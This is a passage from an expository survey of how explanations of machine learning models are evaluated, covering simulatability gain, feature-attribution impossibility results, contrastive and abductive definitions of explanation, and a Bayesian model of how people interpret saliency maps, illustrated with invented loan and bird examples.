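| 5. Can pigeons fly over rivers? | yes | yes | | | | | 0 |
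| 6. Are robins flightless? | no | no | | | | | |

The reader was right about four of the six predictable questions, so precision is 4/6, or 0.67. The unpredictable questions don't count against the explanation. The fifteen similarities add up to 3.42 and average 0.23, so generality is 0.77. That is somewhat too high, because "Are robins flightless?" shares no words with the other questions and so counts as completely different, although it is about the same thing. A measure of meaning, such as cosine similarity, would probably place it closer to the rest.

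The definition needs some changes when outputs are longer than "yes" or "no", because nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) let *h*(*x*′) be a set of possible outputs instead of a single one. If a model says that a summary should include the key event, and the next article is about the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics, the reader expects a summary that mentions the ceremony. An input is predictable if the explanation makes this set much smaller than the set of all possible outputs, and the prediction is correct if the model's output is in the smaller set. No reader could list every member of that set, so in practice the researchers break the explanation into separate pieces of information and count how many appear in the output.

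### What the explanation adds

A precision of 0.67 could be good or bad, depending on how well the reader would have done without the explanation. Someone who knew only that the model had said "yes" about sparrows might have predicted the answer about eagles anyway. Mayne and colleagues therefore measure the reader's accuracy twice on the same inputs. The reader sees the original question, the model's answer and the new question both times, but sees the explanation only once. The difference is the simulatability gain, an idea they take from Hase, Zhang and colleagues:

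simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A reader who is already right 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points. Mayne and colleagues allow for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain that was possible, which gives the normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = simulatability gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 and the NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30. Out of 100 predictions, the reader would get 30 wrong without the explanation and 21 wrong with it. This is a net figure, since the explanation might have corrected twelve predictions and made three others wrong. An NSG of 1 means the explanation makes every prediction correct, and 0 means it makes no net difference to accuracy.

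A negative NSG means that the explanation misleads the reader, and the score has no fixed lower limit. If accuracy falls from 0.95 without the explanation to 0.80 with it, the NSG is −0.15/0.05, or −3. The score is also unstable when the reader already predicts well without the explanation. If accuracy with the explanation changes by two percentage points, the NSG changes by about 0.07 when accuracy without it was 0.70, but by 0.40 when that accuracy was 0.95.

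Even a perfect explanation may not reach an NSG of 1, because many language models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues calculated the score of an ideal reader who always predicts the model's most common answer. The highest attainable NSG was 0.78 for one model and 0.91 for another.

### Empty ways to satisfy the definition

An explanation can get perfect scores for both precision and generality even if it lets people predict very few of the model's answers. Suppose the model in the example had explained its answer with "sparrows can fly, as pigeons and robins can". This allows only two predictions, for questions 5 and 6, and both are correct, so precision is 1. Generality is also 1, because it measures how varied the predictable inputs are, not how many there are, and the two questions have no words in common. The new explanation therefore scores higher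 than "all birds can fly" on both measures, even though it covers two questions instead of six.

A vaguer explanation, such as "sparrows have what flight requires", might allow no predictions, which makes its precision zero divided by zero. If the researcher leaves such explanations out of the average, a model scores higher by being vague whenever a clear explanation would have been wrong. When the outputs are free text, vagueness can raise the score directly, because a reader who expects almost any summary will rarely be wrong.

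Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, found the same weakness in scores that check whether a model's factual statements are supported. Among the leading models tested on reports of races, the one with the highest precision, 0.89, covered only 46% of the relevant facts and ranked last when the score also included coverage.

For explanations, the obvious remedy is to report how often the reader could make a prediction. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports this along with two measures of accuracy. In the sparrow example, the reader guesses on 60% of the ten questions (the guess rate) and is right on 67% of those guesses (selective accuracy), which is 40% of all the questions (overall accuracy). For the explanation "as pigeons and robins can", overall accuracy falls to 20%. Simulatability gain offers similar protection if the reader has to predict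 an answer for every input, because a vague explanation then leaves accuracy unchanged.

A trivial model can still achieve a high gain. Suppose a model answers "yes" to every question and explains, "I always answer 'yes'." Readers who believe this will predict every answer correctly. If they would otherwise have expected correct answers, and half of the correct answers are "no", their accuracy rises from 0.50 to 1 and the NSG is 1. The explanation deserves this score because it is a complete and true account of what the model does, but the model is useless. A requirement on explanations therefore needs a separate requirement on the accuracy of the answers.

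Mayne and colleagues found a real model much like this one. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, almost always chose the same class. In their main test, readers always saw one of the model's earlier answers, and Qwen3-0.6B had the smallest gain of the 18 models. A further test compared readers who had seen an earlier answer and its explanation with readers who had seen neither. In that test, Qwen3-0.6B had the largest gain of the six models, partly because readers who have seen one answer can predict most of the others when a model rarely changes its answer.

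Lopsided answers also make accuracy a poor measure. If a model answers "yes" to 95 questions out of 100, a reader who always predicts "yes" is 95% accurate without understanding anything. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, met this problem when they tested whether readers could tell that a cue, such as a user's stated opinion, had changed a model's answer. The share of changed answers depends on how persuasive the cue is. They scored readers with the geometric mean of two rates:

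G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

A reader who always gives the same verdict gets one of the two rates completely wrong and scores 0.

An explanation can also improve the reader's predictions without helping them understand the model. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models study examples of a classifier's outputs and then predict its outputs on new texts. In some experiments, they replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" so that the language models could not just classify the texts on their own. They then added a deliberately uninformative explanation that only linked each label to its real name, such as "Class_0" to "surgeon", and gave no information about how the classifier reached its decisions. This explanation outscored every other method of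 the same type.

Given only the task and the names, with no explanation, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The classifier had got half of the test texts wrong, so a simulator that classified every text correctly would have scored 0.5. To score above 0.7, the simulators must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Subtracting the accuracy without an explanation removes this undeserved credit, but it would not expose the explanation that merely decoded the labels, because that explanation did raise accuracy.

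### Why simulatability is narrower than faithfulness

A printout of a model's weights is faithful but not simulatable, because no person can use it to predict the model's outputs. A simulatability score therefore depends on the reader as well as the explanation. "Sparrows are passerines, and passerines can fly" would let a birdwatcher who knows that robins are passerines predict the model's answer about robins, while many other people would have to say "cannot tell".

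The test also covers less than a claim of faithfulness does, because it checks only the model's final answers on the inputs the researcher tried. A model could follow its stated rule on all ten questions and depart from it on the eleventh. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022) nevertheless classes simulatability as a type of faithfulness, relying on the premise that Jacovi and Goldberg set out about matching predictions and matching reasoning.

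### When attractive axioms do not help prediction

A researcher might choose an explanation method because it satisfies sensible mathematical conditions, or axioms, instead of testing its explanations on readers. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that two popular axioms don't guarantee that an explanation helps anyone predict the model. The theorem concerns feature attributions, which assign a number to each feature of an input and which saliency maps display. It covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods.

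Both methods compare the input with a baseline, which may be a single reference input or a collection of them, such as the training data. The first axiom, completeness, requires the attributions to add up to the model's output on the input minus its average output on the baseline. The second, linearity, applies when a model's output is a sum of separate contributions, one from each feature. Each feature's attribution must then be the same as it would be if that feature's contribution were the whole model.

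An invented example shows how these conditions can fail a user. A model scores applications for a subsidised loan, and an applicant who earns £50,000 wants to know whether earning slightly more would help. In model A, the chance of approval rises from 0.55 at £45,000 to 0.60 at £50,000 and 0.65 at £55,000. In model B, it falls from 0.65 to 0.60 to 0.55 over the same range. Both models give a chance of 0.20 at the baseline of no income. If income is the only feature, completeness fixes its attribution at 0.60 − 0.20, or 0.40, in both models, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning slightly more would help or hurt.

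Changing the output at the baseline from 0.20 to 0.60 would make the attribution zero in both models, although income would matter just as much to this applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this in their proof by constructing a model for any combination of behaviour near the input and attribution. When there are many features, linearity lets them do this one feature at a time.

To state the result exactly, they imagine a user who sees only the attributions and has to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the user's chance of being right when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity is the chance of being right when the second is. Both are worst cases, taken over all the models that behave in that way. The theorem says that

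specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem has two further conditions. First, the feature must be able to take values outside the range the user is asking about, and some of the baseline must lie outside that range. Second, the user must be unable to rule out models that follow either behaviour inside the range and consist of straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size easily meet the second condition. A user who knew the model was linear could rule such models out, and the attributions would be reliable.

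The limit concerns the worst case, so attributions could still work well on the models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as taking its gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. For a small enough change, the gradient provably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while the theorem still limits SHAP and Integrated Gradients on this question.

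Attributions can support better predictions when the reader has more than numbers to work with. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model used attributions put into words to predict another model's answers to counterfactual questions. Attributions that pointed to whole sentences of evidence helped most, and rewriting the evidence in more fluent prose brought only very small gains. These results are consistent with the theorem, which assumes a user who has only the attributions, because the predicting model could also read the evidence and draw on its own knowledge.

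Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first decide exactly what they want to know and then consider running the model on many nearby inputs. For ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change to the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. They assume that the model's output never changes faster than its input.

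## Defining contrast, selection and simplicity

A rejected loan applicant probably wants a short answer about her own case, even though running the model on thousands of nearby inputs would tell her a lot about how it behaves. Psychologists have found that when people give short answers, they tend to address a contrast, select a few causes and favour simplicity. Researchers have defined all three, and their definitions can lead to different answers about the same refusal.

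Suppose a lender's model adds up points for four features. It refuses anyone with fewer than 6 points, offers a small loan for 6 or 7, and offers a full loan for 8 or 9. An applicant called Ruth has 1 point.

| Feature | Points | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Earns at least £40,000 | 4 | no (£31,000) |
| Owes less than £10,000 | 2 | no (£14,000) |
| No missed payment in the past year | 2 | no (one missed) |
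| At least two years in the same job | 1 | yes (six years) |

The point for the job never affects a decision. The other features' points always add up to an even number, and both thresholds are even, so one extra point never moves anyone across a threshold. A good explanation of Ruth's refusal should therefore leave out the job, even though a list of the model's weights would include it.

### Contrast as the smallest change

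*Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) treats the answer to "why this outcome and not that one?" as a change to the input that would have produced the other outcome. The change must contain nothing unnecessary. For yes/no features, the size of the change is the number of features that differ.

If Ruth asks why she didn't get the small loan, two changes qualify. She could have earned £40,000 and owed less than £10,000, or earned £40,000 and not missed the payment. Either change would have given her 7 points. Lower debts and a clean payment record without the higher income would have given her only 5, which is not enough. If she asks about the full loan, only one change qualifies, and it includes all three features. The answer therefore depends on her foil, the alternative she has in mind.

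Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2021) expresses a similar idea with a structural causal model, a set of equations that state how each variable depends on the others. He follows Peter Lipton in requiring the answer to cite a difference: a cause of what happened, paired with the different value that would have helped to bring about the foil. The answer leaves out anything common to both. Miller also covers questions that compare two real cases. Suppose Ruth's neighbour earns £45,000 and owes £6,000. Like her, he has missed a payment and has been in his job for six years. He has 7 points and gets the small loan. If Ruth asks why the lender refused her but not him, the answer is her income and debts. The missed payment counted against both, so it can't explain the difference.

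Neither definition determines which of Ruth's two routes to the small loan the lender should mention. Asher and colleagues call such a decision overdetermined and point out that it lets a lender hide a bias. Suppose the model also gave men 5 extra points. If Ruth had been a man, she would have had 6 points and received the small loan. The lender could still truthfully tell her that she would have received it with a higher income and lower debts. Asher and colleagues therefore require a fair explanation to include any prejudicial factor that would have changed the outcome, even if another counterfactual is enough to answer the question.

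They also require the explanation to correct whatever belief made the outcome surprising. If Ruth thought that only some of the features mattered, the lender should describe a change to the others that would have got her the loan. The lender can do this if she thought that only debts mattered, because a higher income and a clean payment record would have been enough. But if she thought that only income mattered, no counterfactual meets the condition even though her belief was incomplete, because no change to the other features would have got her the loan while her income stayed the same.

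The smallest change may also make no sense to a person. Asher and colleagues note that programs for finding counterfactuals are much the same as programs for finding adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny alterations that make a model change its answer. Such an alteration explains what the model does but may be unrelated to what the model is meant to assess. The definition also treats features as independent, which the three researchers acknowledge is usually false. For example, Ruth might have to change jobs to earn £40,000.

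### Contrast inside a neural network

Ruth's lender uses a table that anyone can read. A neural network instead turns an input into a long list of internal numbers, called a representation, and often scores each outcome by applying a different set of weights to that list. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues use these weights to isolate the part of the representation that separates the actual answer from the foil. They subtract the foil's weights from the actual answer's, which gives a direction in the representation, and keep only the part of the representation that lies along it. They then test how much a word or concept in the input contributes to that part.

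Suppose a second lender has a network in which each mark against Ruth adds the following amounts to the scores.

| Mark against Ruth | Refusal | Small loan | Full loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| High debts | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Missed payment | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A saliency map for "refusal" would rank low income first. But low income adds just as much to the small loan's score, so it doesn't affect the choice between refusal and the small loan. The missed payment favours refusal over the small loan the most, with a difference of 2, followed by her debts, with a difference of 1. If the foil is the full loan, low income again matters most, with a difference of 3.

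Jacovi and colleagues applied the method to judging whether one sentence follows from another and to identifying a person's profession from a short biography. They reported that it explained the models' decisions in finer detail than explanations without a foil, because it could show which alternative label a feature of the text helped to rule out.

The method finds what separates two outcomes but not how much would have to change. With the original points table, it would give the same relative weights for either foil because a single total determines all three outcomes, yet Ruth needs two changes for the small loan and three for the full one. The method can also compare the actual answer with every other label, but it can't identify which one a particular person had in mind.

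### Selection by what the listener already knows

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2005 that takes account of the listener's knowledge. They represent it as the set of situations that the listener considers possible. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, summarise the definition as four conditions on a cited fact or set of facts:

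1. The outcome to be explained occurs in every situation that the listener considers possible.
2. The cited facts cause the outcome in every possible situation in which they are true.
3. No smaller part of the cited facts would meet condition 2.
4. The cited facts are false in at least one situation that the listener considers possible, so the listener doesn't already know them.

Suppose Ruth has seen the points table and knows that her debts are too high. She isn't sure whether the lender counted her £10,000 in overtime, which would take her income to £41,000, or whether a missed phone bill is on her file. Given the refusal, either the lender ignored the overtime, the bill is on her file, or, as is the case here, both.

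"We didn't count your overtime" and "There is a missed bill on your file" both pass all four conditions. When both problems are present, correcting only one would not have got her the loan, but most accounts of causation still count each as a cause because each would have made the difference without the other. Her debts fail condition 4 because she knows about them. The full answer, that both problems are present, fails condition 3 because each half would do as an explanation alone. The definition therefore excludes the most informative answer and gives no reason to prefer either of the shorter ones.

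### Selection by what helps the listener

Harding and colleagues keep condition 1 and reject the other three. In their account, "because" states a cause, and the best cause to state is the one that most improves what the listener goes on to do, less the cost of saying and understanding it. Their model starts with a listener who takes a message literally and rules out every situation in which it is false. The listener then chooses an action by its expected payoff. A speaker who knows the true situation works out what the listener would do after each message *m*, and chooses a message with a probability proportional to

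exp(β × (usefulness of *m* − cost of *m*))

Usefulness is the payoff the listener can expect after hearing *m*. The number β measures how reliably the speaker picks the best message, and if β is infinite, the speaker always picks it.

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 90% chance that the overtime was the only problem, a 5% chance that it was only the bill, and a 5% chance that it was both. The loan is worth £1,000 to her. She can spend £200 on proving her overtime, £200 on clearing the bill, or £400 on doing both, and then reapply. On her original beliefs, proving the overtime alone has an expected value of £700, and doing both has an expected value of £600. The table shows what happens when both problems are present.

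| Message | What Ruth does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | proves her overtime | −£200 |
| "We didn't count your overtime" | proves her overtime | −£200 |
| "There is a missed bill on your file" | does both | £600 |
| Both of these | does both | £600 |

The message about the overtime is true, but it only confirms what she suspected. After hearing about the bill, she thinks it equally likely that the bill was the only problem or one of two, so dealing with both is worth her while. She would do the same after hearing the longer message, which takes slightly more effort to give, so the speaker should mention only the bill. If the shorter message had left her worse off, the speaker should have given the full answer that Halpern and Pearl's condition 3 excludes.

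Harding and colleagues define the goodness of an explanation as the listener's expected payoff with it minus the payoff without it. Their definition uses a more sophisticated listener, who also considers why the speaker chose that message over the others. In Ruth's case this listener acts just as the literal one does, and the goodness of mentioning the bill is £600 − (−£200), or £800. This measure resembles the simulatability gain, but it is based on the success of the listener's actions instead of the accuracy of their predictions.

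### Where the two accounts disagree

Under both accounts, a good explanation usually cites something the listener doesn't know. Halpern and Pearl require this in their condition 4, while in the other account it normally follows from usefulness, because repeating a known cause rarely changes what anyone does. Harding and colleagues give an exception. Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows his lateness is one reason, but wonders whether forgetting Charlie's birthday is another. He asks their friend Alice, who has time to mention only one cause. If the birthday had mattered, Alice would have mentioned it, since Bob already intends to apologise for being late. So when she answers "because you were late", he can infer that the birthday wasn't a reason and he shouldn't bring it up. He scores 1 for the right apology and −1 for the wrong one. He would average 0 by guessing, and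 Alice's answer raises this to 1. Condition 4 would have ruled the answer out, because Bob already knew he was late.

The example depends on the time limit. If Alice could easily have given a full answer, "only because you were late" would have been clearer. But every explanation leaves out most of the causes, and people draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Bob can learn something from Alice not mentioning the birthday only because he expects her to be helpful.

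The accounts also differ when the listener knows the facts but not which of them matter. Most loan applicants are in this position, since they know their own income and debts but have never seen the lender's rule. As the four conditions stand, no fact about themselves would count as an explanation, because they know it already. Condition 2 would exclude many of these facts too, because applicants can imagine a rule under which income, say, plays no part. (Halpern and Pearl also have a more general definition, in which an explanation can include information about the causal structure.)

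Harding and colleagues illustrate their answer with a thatched house that burns down in a drought. Bob, whose own house is thatched, doesn't know whether thatch, drought or some combination of them causes fires. In fact both were necessary. Naming either cause would rule out one of the four rules he considers possible, so the two answers are equally informative, but the only decision Bob faces is whether to replace his roof. Replacing it is worth 0, and keeping it is worth 1 if thatch is harmless and −1 otherwise. The expected value of keeping it is −1 after he hears about the thatch and −⅓ after he hears about the drought. A perfectly rational Bob would replace the roof either way, so mentioning the thatch is better only if Bob sometimes makes mistakes. If his own β is 1, he replaces the roof with probability 73% after hearing about the thatch and 58% after hearing about the drought.

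The speaker often doesn't know what the listener will have to decide. In that case, Harding and colleagues assume that the listener has a general interest in control, which they model as a game. The listener picks one variable to change and scores a point in each situation where changing it would alter the outcome. Suppose 30% of a lender's applicants have low incomes and 5% have missed a payment, and the lender refuses only those with both problems. Changing the payment record would alter the decision for the 30% with low incomes, while changing the income would alter it for only the 5% with a missed payment. The speaker should therefore cite the missed payment, the rarer cause. If either problem is enough for a refusal, changing the payment record would alter the decision for the 70% with adequate incomes, and changing the income would alter it for the 95% with clean records. The speaker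 should then cite the low income, the more common cause. This matches the reversal in the experiments with Billy and Suzy, without requiring a rule that speakers cite what is abnormal.

The same reasoning applies to how specific a cause should be. In another of their examples, a pigeon that pecks at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. A listener who hears "because it is scarlet" may infer that crimson would not have worked, since the speaker could have said "red". Similarly, "because you earn £31,000" might lead Ruth to think that £35,000 would have been enough, whereas "because you earn less than £40,000" would not.

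This account captures more of the psychology of selection than Halpern and Pearl's four conditions do, but it needs much more information. A developer would have to estimate what each user believes, what they might do and how much each result is worth to them. The speaker in the examples also knows the true causes and wants only to help. A lender may not want to help, and a language model may not have accurate information about why it gave an answer. The account can't yet represent a listener who learns that a variable exists, as Ruth would if she didn't know that lenders looked at phone bills. In the general game, any change to the outcome scores a point, so the small loan and the full loan count as the same foil.

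### Simplicity as a small sufficient set

Another approach is the abductive explanation, which Asher and colleagues describe as a set of facts about the input that guarantees the model's output whatever the values of the other features, and would no longer do so if any fact were removed. Ruth's refusal has two such explanations. "She earns less than £40,000" is enough alone, because the other features are worth at most 5 points. "She owes at least £10,000 and has missed a payment" is also enough, because income and job are worth at most 5 points.

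A program can find such a set by starting with all four facts and trying to omit each in turn. If any values of the omitted features could then change the decision, it puts the fact back. The result depends on the order, since omitting income first leaves the debts and the missed payment, while omitting the debts first leaves only income. Neither set contains an unnecessary fact, but income alone is the smallest such set.

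Each of these checks may take a long time, because the number of combinations doubles with every omitted yes/no feature. They belong to NP, a class of problems whose answers are easy to confirm once found but may be very hard to find. Asher and colleagues show that, starting from a counterfactual, the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of facts. Confirming that a set is the smallest possible is harder, because there may be a smaller one that doesn't overlap with it. With 30 features, a program that tried every set of five would have 142,506 to check.

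Someone who knows a sufficient set for refusal, such as an income below £40,000, can correctly predict the decision for every applicant it describes. But the set is a poor guide to what Ruth should do. If she raised her income to £40,000 and changed nothing else, she would have 5 points and the lender would still refuse her. She has two guarantees of refusal and has to remove both to get a loan. Asher and colleagues expect counterfactuals to be shorter than sufficient sets in most cases, because a counterfactual can leave the applicant's other features unstated. But Ruth's counterfactual needs two changes, while her smallest sufficient set has one fact.

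Counting facts is also a crude measure of simplicity as people experience it. The count doesn't depend on how familiar each fact is or whether one fact explains another. Harding and colleagues treat simplicity as a matter of effort, including the effort of understanding. They compare "the short circuit caused the fire" with "the most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire". Both may refer to the same event, but most listeners would find the second harder to understand.

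### When a learned rule helps or harms

A more direct test of simplicity is whether people can use the explanation. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a game strategy that a program had learned. They measured the explanatory effect, which is the accuracy of people who study an explanation minus the accuracy of people who learn from examples alone. They call an explanation beneficial if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative. They proposed that an explanation has to fall within a "cognitive window" with two limits.

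One limit concerns learning the rule. They assume that people learn by searching through possible rules, and that a rule is harmful if it belongs to a larger set of possibilities than they can search. The largest manageable number of possibilities is

B = *m*ⁿ × *p*^((1+*j*)*n*)

Here *m* is the number of templates a clause of the rule can follow, *p* is the number of basic concepts, *j* is the maximum number of conditions in a clause, and *n* is the number of clauses that everyone in the group can understand. Their game had four templates, two concepts and at most two conditions per clause. The limit is 1,024 possibilities for a group that can understand two clauses, and about a million for a group that can understand four.

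The other limit is on how much a person must keep track of while applying the rule, which Ai and colleagues measure by counting symbols. For example, a noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the board itself, and working out a single move takes 34. They predict no benefit from an explanation if using it takes at least as many symbols as solving the problem with only the basic concepts.

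The loan rule fits into two clauses: the lender refuses anyone who earns less than £40,000, and anyone who owes at least £10,000 and has missed a payment. With these clauses, a user doesn't have to add up points. Instructions to add the points and compare the total with 6 would be an accurate explanation but would save Ruth no work, so by the second limit they should not help someone who already has the table.

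Trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect among undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German school or workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Ai and colleagues attributed this to the adults' familiarity with the game and to the children being given too much information. They therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns to claim nine territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three of the same resource. Few people would notice that its possible moves and wins correspond exactly to those of noughts and crosses.

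Participants first chose the best move in 15 positions, of which five could be won in one move, five in two and five in three. They then trained on nine positions. Everyone saw which of two moves was correct, but one group also saw explanations in words and pictures, based on the program's strategy. Finally, they answered rotated or reflected versions of the original 15 questions. The analysis covered 58 of the 90 Mechanical Turk workers, 29 in each group, excluding those whose initial scores were very high or very low.

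The explanations helped with positions that took two moves to win, where the group that saw them did better afterwards than the group that had not (p = 0.028). They made no clear difference for one-move wins, where applying the learned rule took at least as much effort as looking for the winning move. For three-move wins, the accuracy of people who saw the explanations fell (p = 0.005). The part of the strategy that covers these wins has seven clauses when written out in full.

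The results fit the window but are a weak test of where its limits lie. Ai and colleagues used participants' written descriptions of their own strategies to estimate how many clauses people could manage. The estimates were two for the Mechanical Turk workers and four for a group of students. They collected these descriptions after the training whose effects they wanted to explain. They also counted the lack of a significant effect on one-move wins as confirmation of the second limit, although a small benefit could have gone undetected. The student experiment adds little because the analysis included only nine students, and only two of them had learned without explanations. The harm to three-move play is still important, because the explanations were correct and would have met a requirement for accuracy alone.

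The window measures difficulty but doesn't cover the preference for simple explanations that Lombrozo found. That preference can lead people to favour a less probable explanation. The window's limits apply to rules written as logic programs, so a developer would need another way to count clauses in a paragraph from a language model.

### Scoring explanations of a network's internal workings

In mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal processes by which a network produces its outputs, researchers instead value simplicity as a sign that an explanation is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collected the virtues that several philosophies of science attribute to good theories and defined each one. They consider three the most important for choosing between explanations: simplicity, fruitfulness (success at predicting new data) and being hard to vary.

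They give three measures of simplicity, which can rank the same explanations differently. Parsimony counts the things that an explanation refers to, conciseness is the length of its description in bits, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that could generate it. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small edit would raise the value of

log(accuracy of *E*) − complexity of *E*

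Ruth's points table fails this test as an explanation of the lender's decisions, because deleting the point for the job would simplify it without changing any decision. The two-clause rule for refusals is better, because removing either clause or any condition would make some of its predictions wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi used a three-level rubric to grade how well four methods take account of each virtue. The main strengths and weaknesses they identify are below.

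| Method | How it explains a network | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | groups similar inputs or internal states and treats each group as one case | testable; the number of groups controls simplicity | gives no causal mechanism; may predict new cases poorly |
| Sparse autoencoders | describe an internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary | testable on new data; the same dictionary serves many inputs | often easy to vary, since some features barely affect the output |
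| Circuit analysis | identifies the connected parts of the network that perform a task | causal and testable by intervention | treats each task separately; appeals to few general laws |
| Compact proofs | turn an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain figure | reward accuracy and simplicity directly | nobody yet knows how to get useful results for much larger networks |

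They consider compact proofs promising because a good explanation of the mechanism allows a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both. The method therefore measures the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity instead of leaving it to a researcher's taste. For sparse autoencoders, they report that measuring simplicity by description length instead of a count of active features gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary size and avoided splitting one feature into many.

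The framework also shows why accuracy is not enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider an explanation that lists every calculation the network performs on an input. Like the printout of a model's weights, this list is completely accurate, and it does well on several other virtues. But it compresses nothing, predicts nothing new and remains almost as accurate after a small change to any one number, so it fails on all three virtues they consider most important.

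The grades are the two researchers' judgements, not measurements of how well anyone understood a network or predicted its behaviour using the methods. The definitions also leave out most of what makes an explanation suit its recipient. A reader's knowledge could matter only through the background theory used to measure description length, and none of the virtues depends on which foil the reader has in mind.

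## Defining how people will interpret an explanation

Harding and colleagues included a listener in their definition of a good explanation, but that listener receives a sentence, which is true or false in each situation the listener considers possible. A saliency map is not a statement, so its reader has to work out what it implies. If a network labels a photograph of a barn "flagpole" and its map highlights the weathervane, the reader may draw the wrong conclusion even if the map is accurate. Some researchers have therefore written mathematical models of how people interpret such explanations. These models make it possible to require that the modelled reader ends up with the right belief about what the network does.

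### Comparing the AI's map with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people think about an AI system much as they think about another person. With nothing else to go on, they expect it to decide as they would, a habit known as belief projection. When they see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have given to justify each possible answer, and they lean towards the answer whose map it resembles. Bayes' rule combines the two steps:

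P(*c* | *e*, *x*) = p(*e* | *c*, *x*) × P(*c* | *x*) / Σ p(*e* | *c*′, *x*) × P(*c*′ | *x*)

Here *x* is the image, *c* is a label such as "barn", and *e* is the saliency map, which gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1. The prior, P(*c* | *x*), is how likely the reader thinks it is, before seeing the map, that the AI chose *c*. The likelihood, p(*e* | *c*, *x*), is how readily the reader would have given that map to justify *c*. The sum runs over all the available labels, and the result is the reader's belief after seeing the map.

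The likelihood depends on how similar the AI's map *e* is to the map *d* that the reader would have drawn for that label:

similarity = Σ *eᵢdᵢ* / (√Σ*eᵢ*² × √Σ*dᵢ*²)

likelihood = λ × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

The sums in the first formula run over the pixels. Similarity is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap.

The exponential comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's universal law of generalisation. People extend what they know about one thing to other things that resemble it, and Shepard found that this tendency declines roughly exponentially as the resemblance weakens. Someone who fell ill after eating a berry will probably avoid berries that look almost the same, but may still eat ones that look quite different. On an exponential curve, each equal step in dissimilarity reduces the tendency by the same proportion. λ, the theory's only adjustable quantity,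 sets how steep the curve is.

As an invented example, divide the photograph of the barn into three regions.

| Region | AI's map | Reader's map for "barn" | Reader's map for "flagpole" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Roof | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Weathervane | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The AI's map has a similarity of 0.36 to the reader's map for "barn" and 0.80 to the one for "flagpole". If λ is 5, the likelihoods are 0.20 and 1.84. A reader who was 80% sure that the AI would answer "barn" multiplies these by 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 0.16 and 0.37. The probability of "flagpole" is then 0.37 / (0.16 + 0.37), or about 69%, so the reader now correctly predicts "flagpole". A reader who started out 95% sure of "barn" would give "flagpole" a probability of only 32% and would still predict the wrong label.

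The λ at the front of the likelihood cancels out, so with two labels only the difference between the similarities matters. A map that resembled both of the reader's own maps equally would not change the reader's beliefs about the label, however faithful it was to the network.

### Testing the theory on 89 photographs

Yang and colleagues preregistered their study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. They used 89 photographs labelled by ResNet-50, a widely used image-classifying network, which had labelled 30 of them correctly. For each photograph, participants guessed which of two labels the network had chosen. One was the true label. The other was the network's answer if it had made a mistake, or a label it easily confused with the true one if it had not.

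A control group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and their average answers served as the prior. Another 46 people also saw the saliency maps. To find out what maps people would have drawn themselves, the researchers asked separate participants to outline the important regions of each photograph. After exclusions, 65 had done this for the true label and 72 for the other label.

The control group expected the true label 73% of the time, although the network had labeled only 34% of the photographs correctly. This fits belief projection, but people may instead assume that an AI is accurate and pick the label they think is true, which would lead to the same answers in this task.

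The maps helped people anticipate the network's mistakes, and the theory predicted the size of the change fairly well.

| Correct guesses about the network | Without a map | With a map | Theory's prediction with a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the network was right | 86% | 83% | 84% |
| When the network was wrong | 33% | 47% | 45% |

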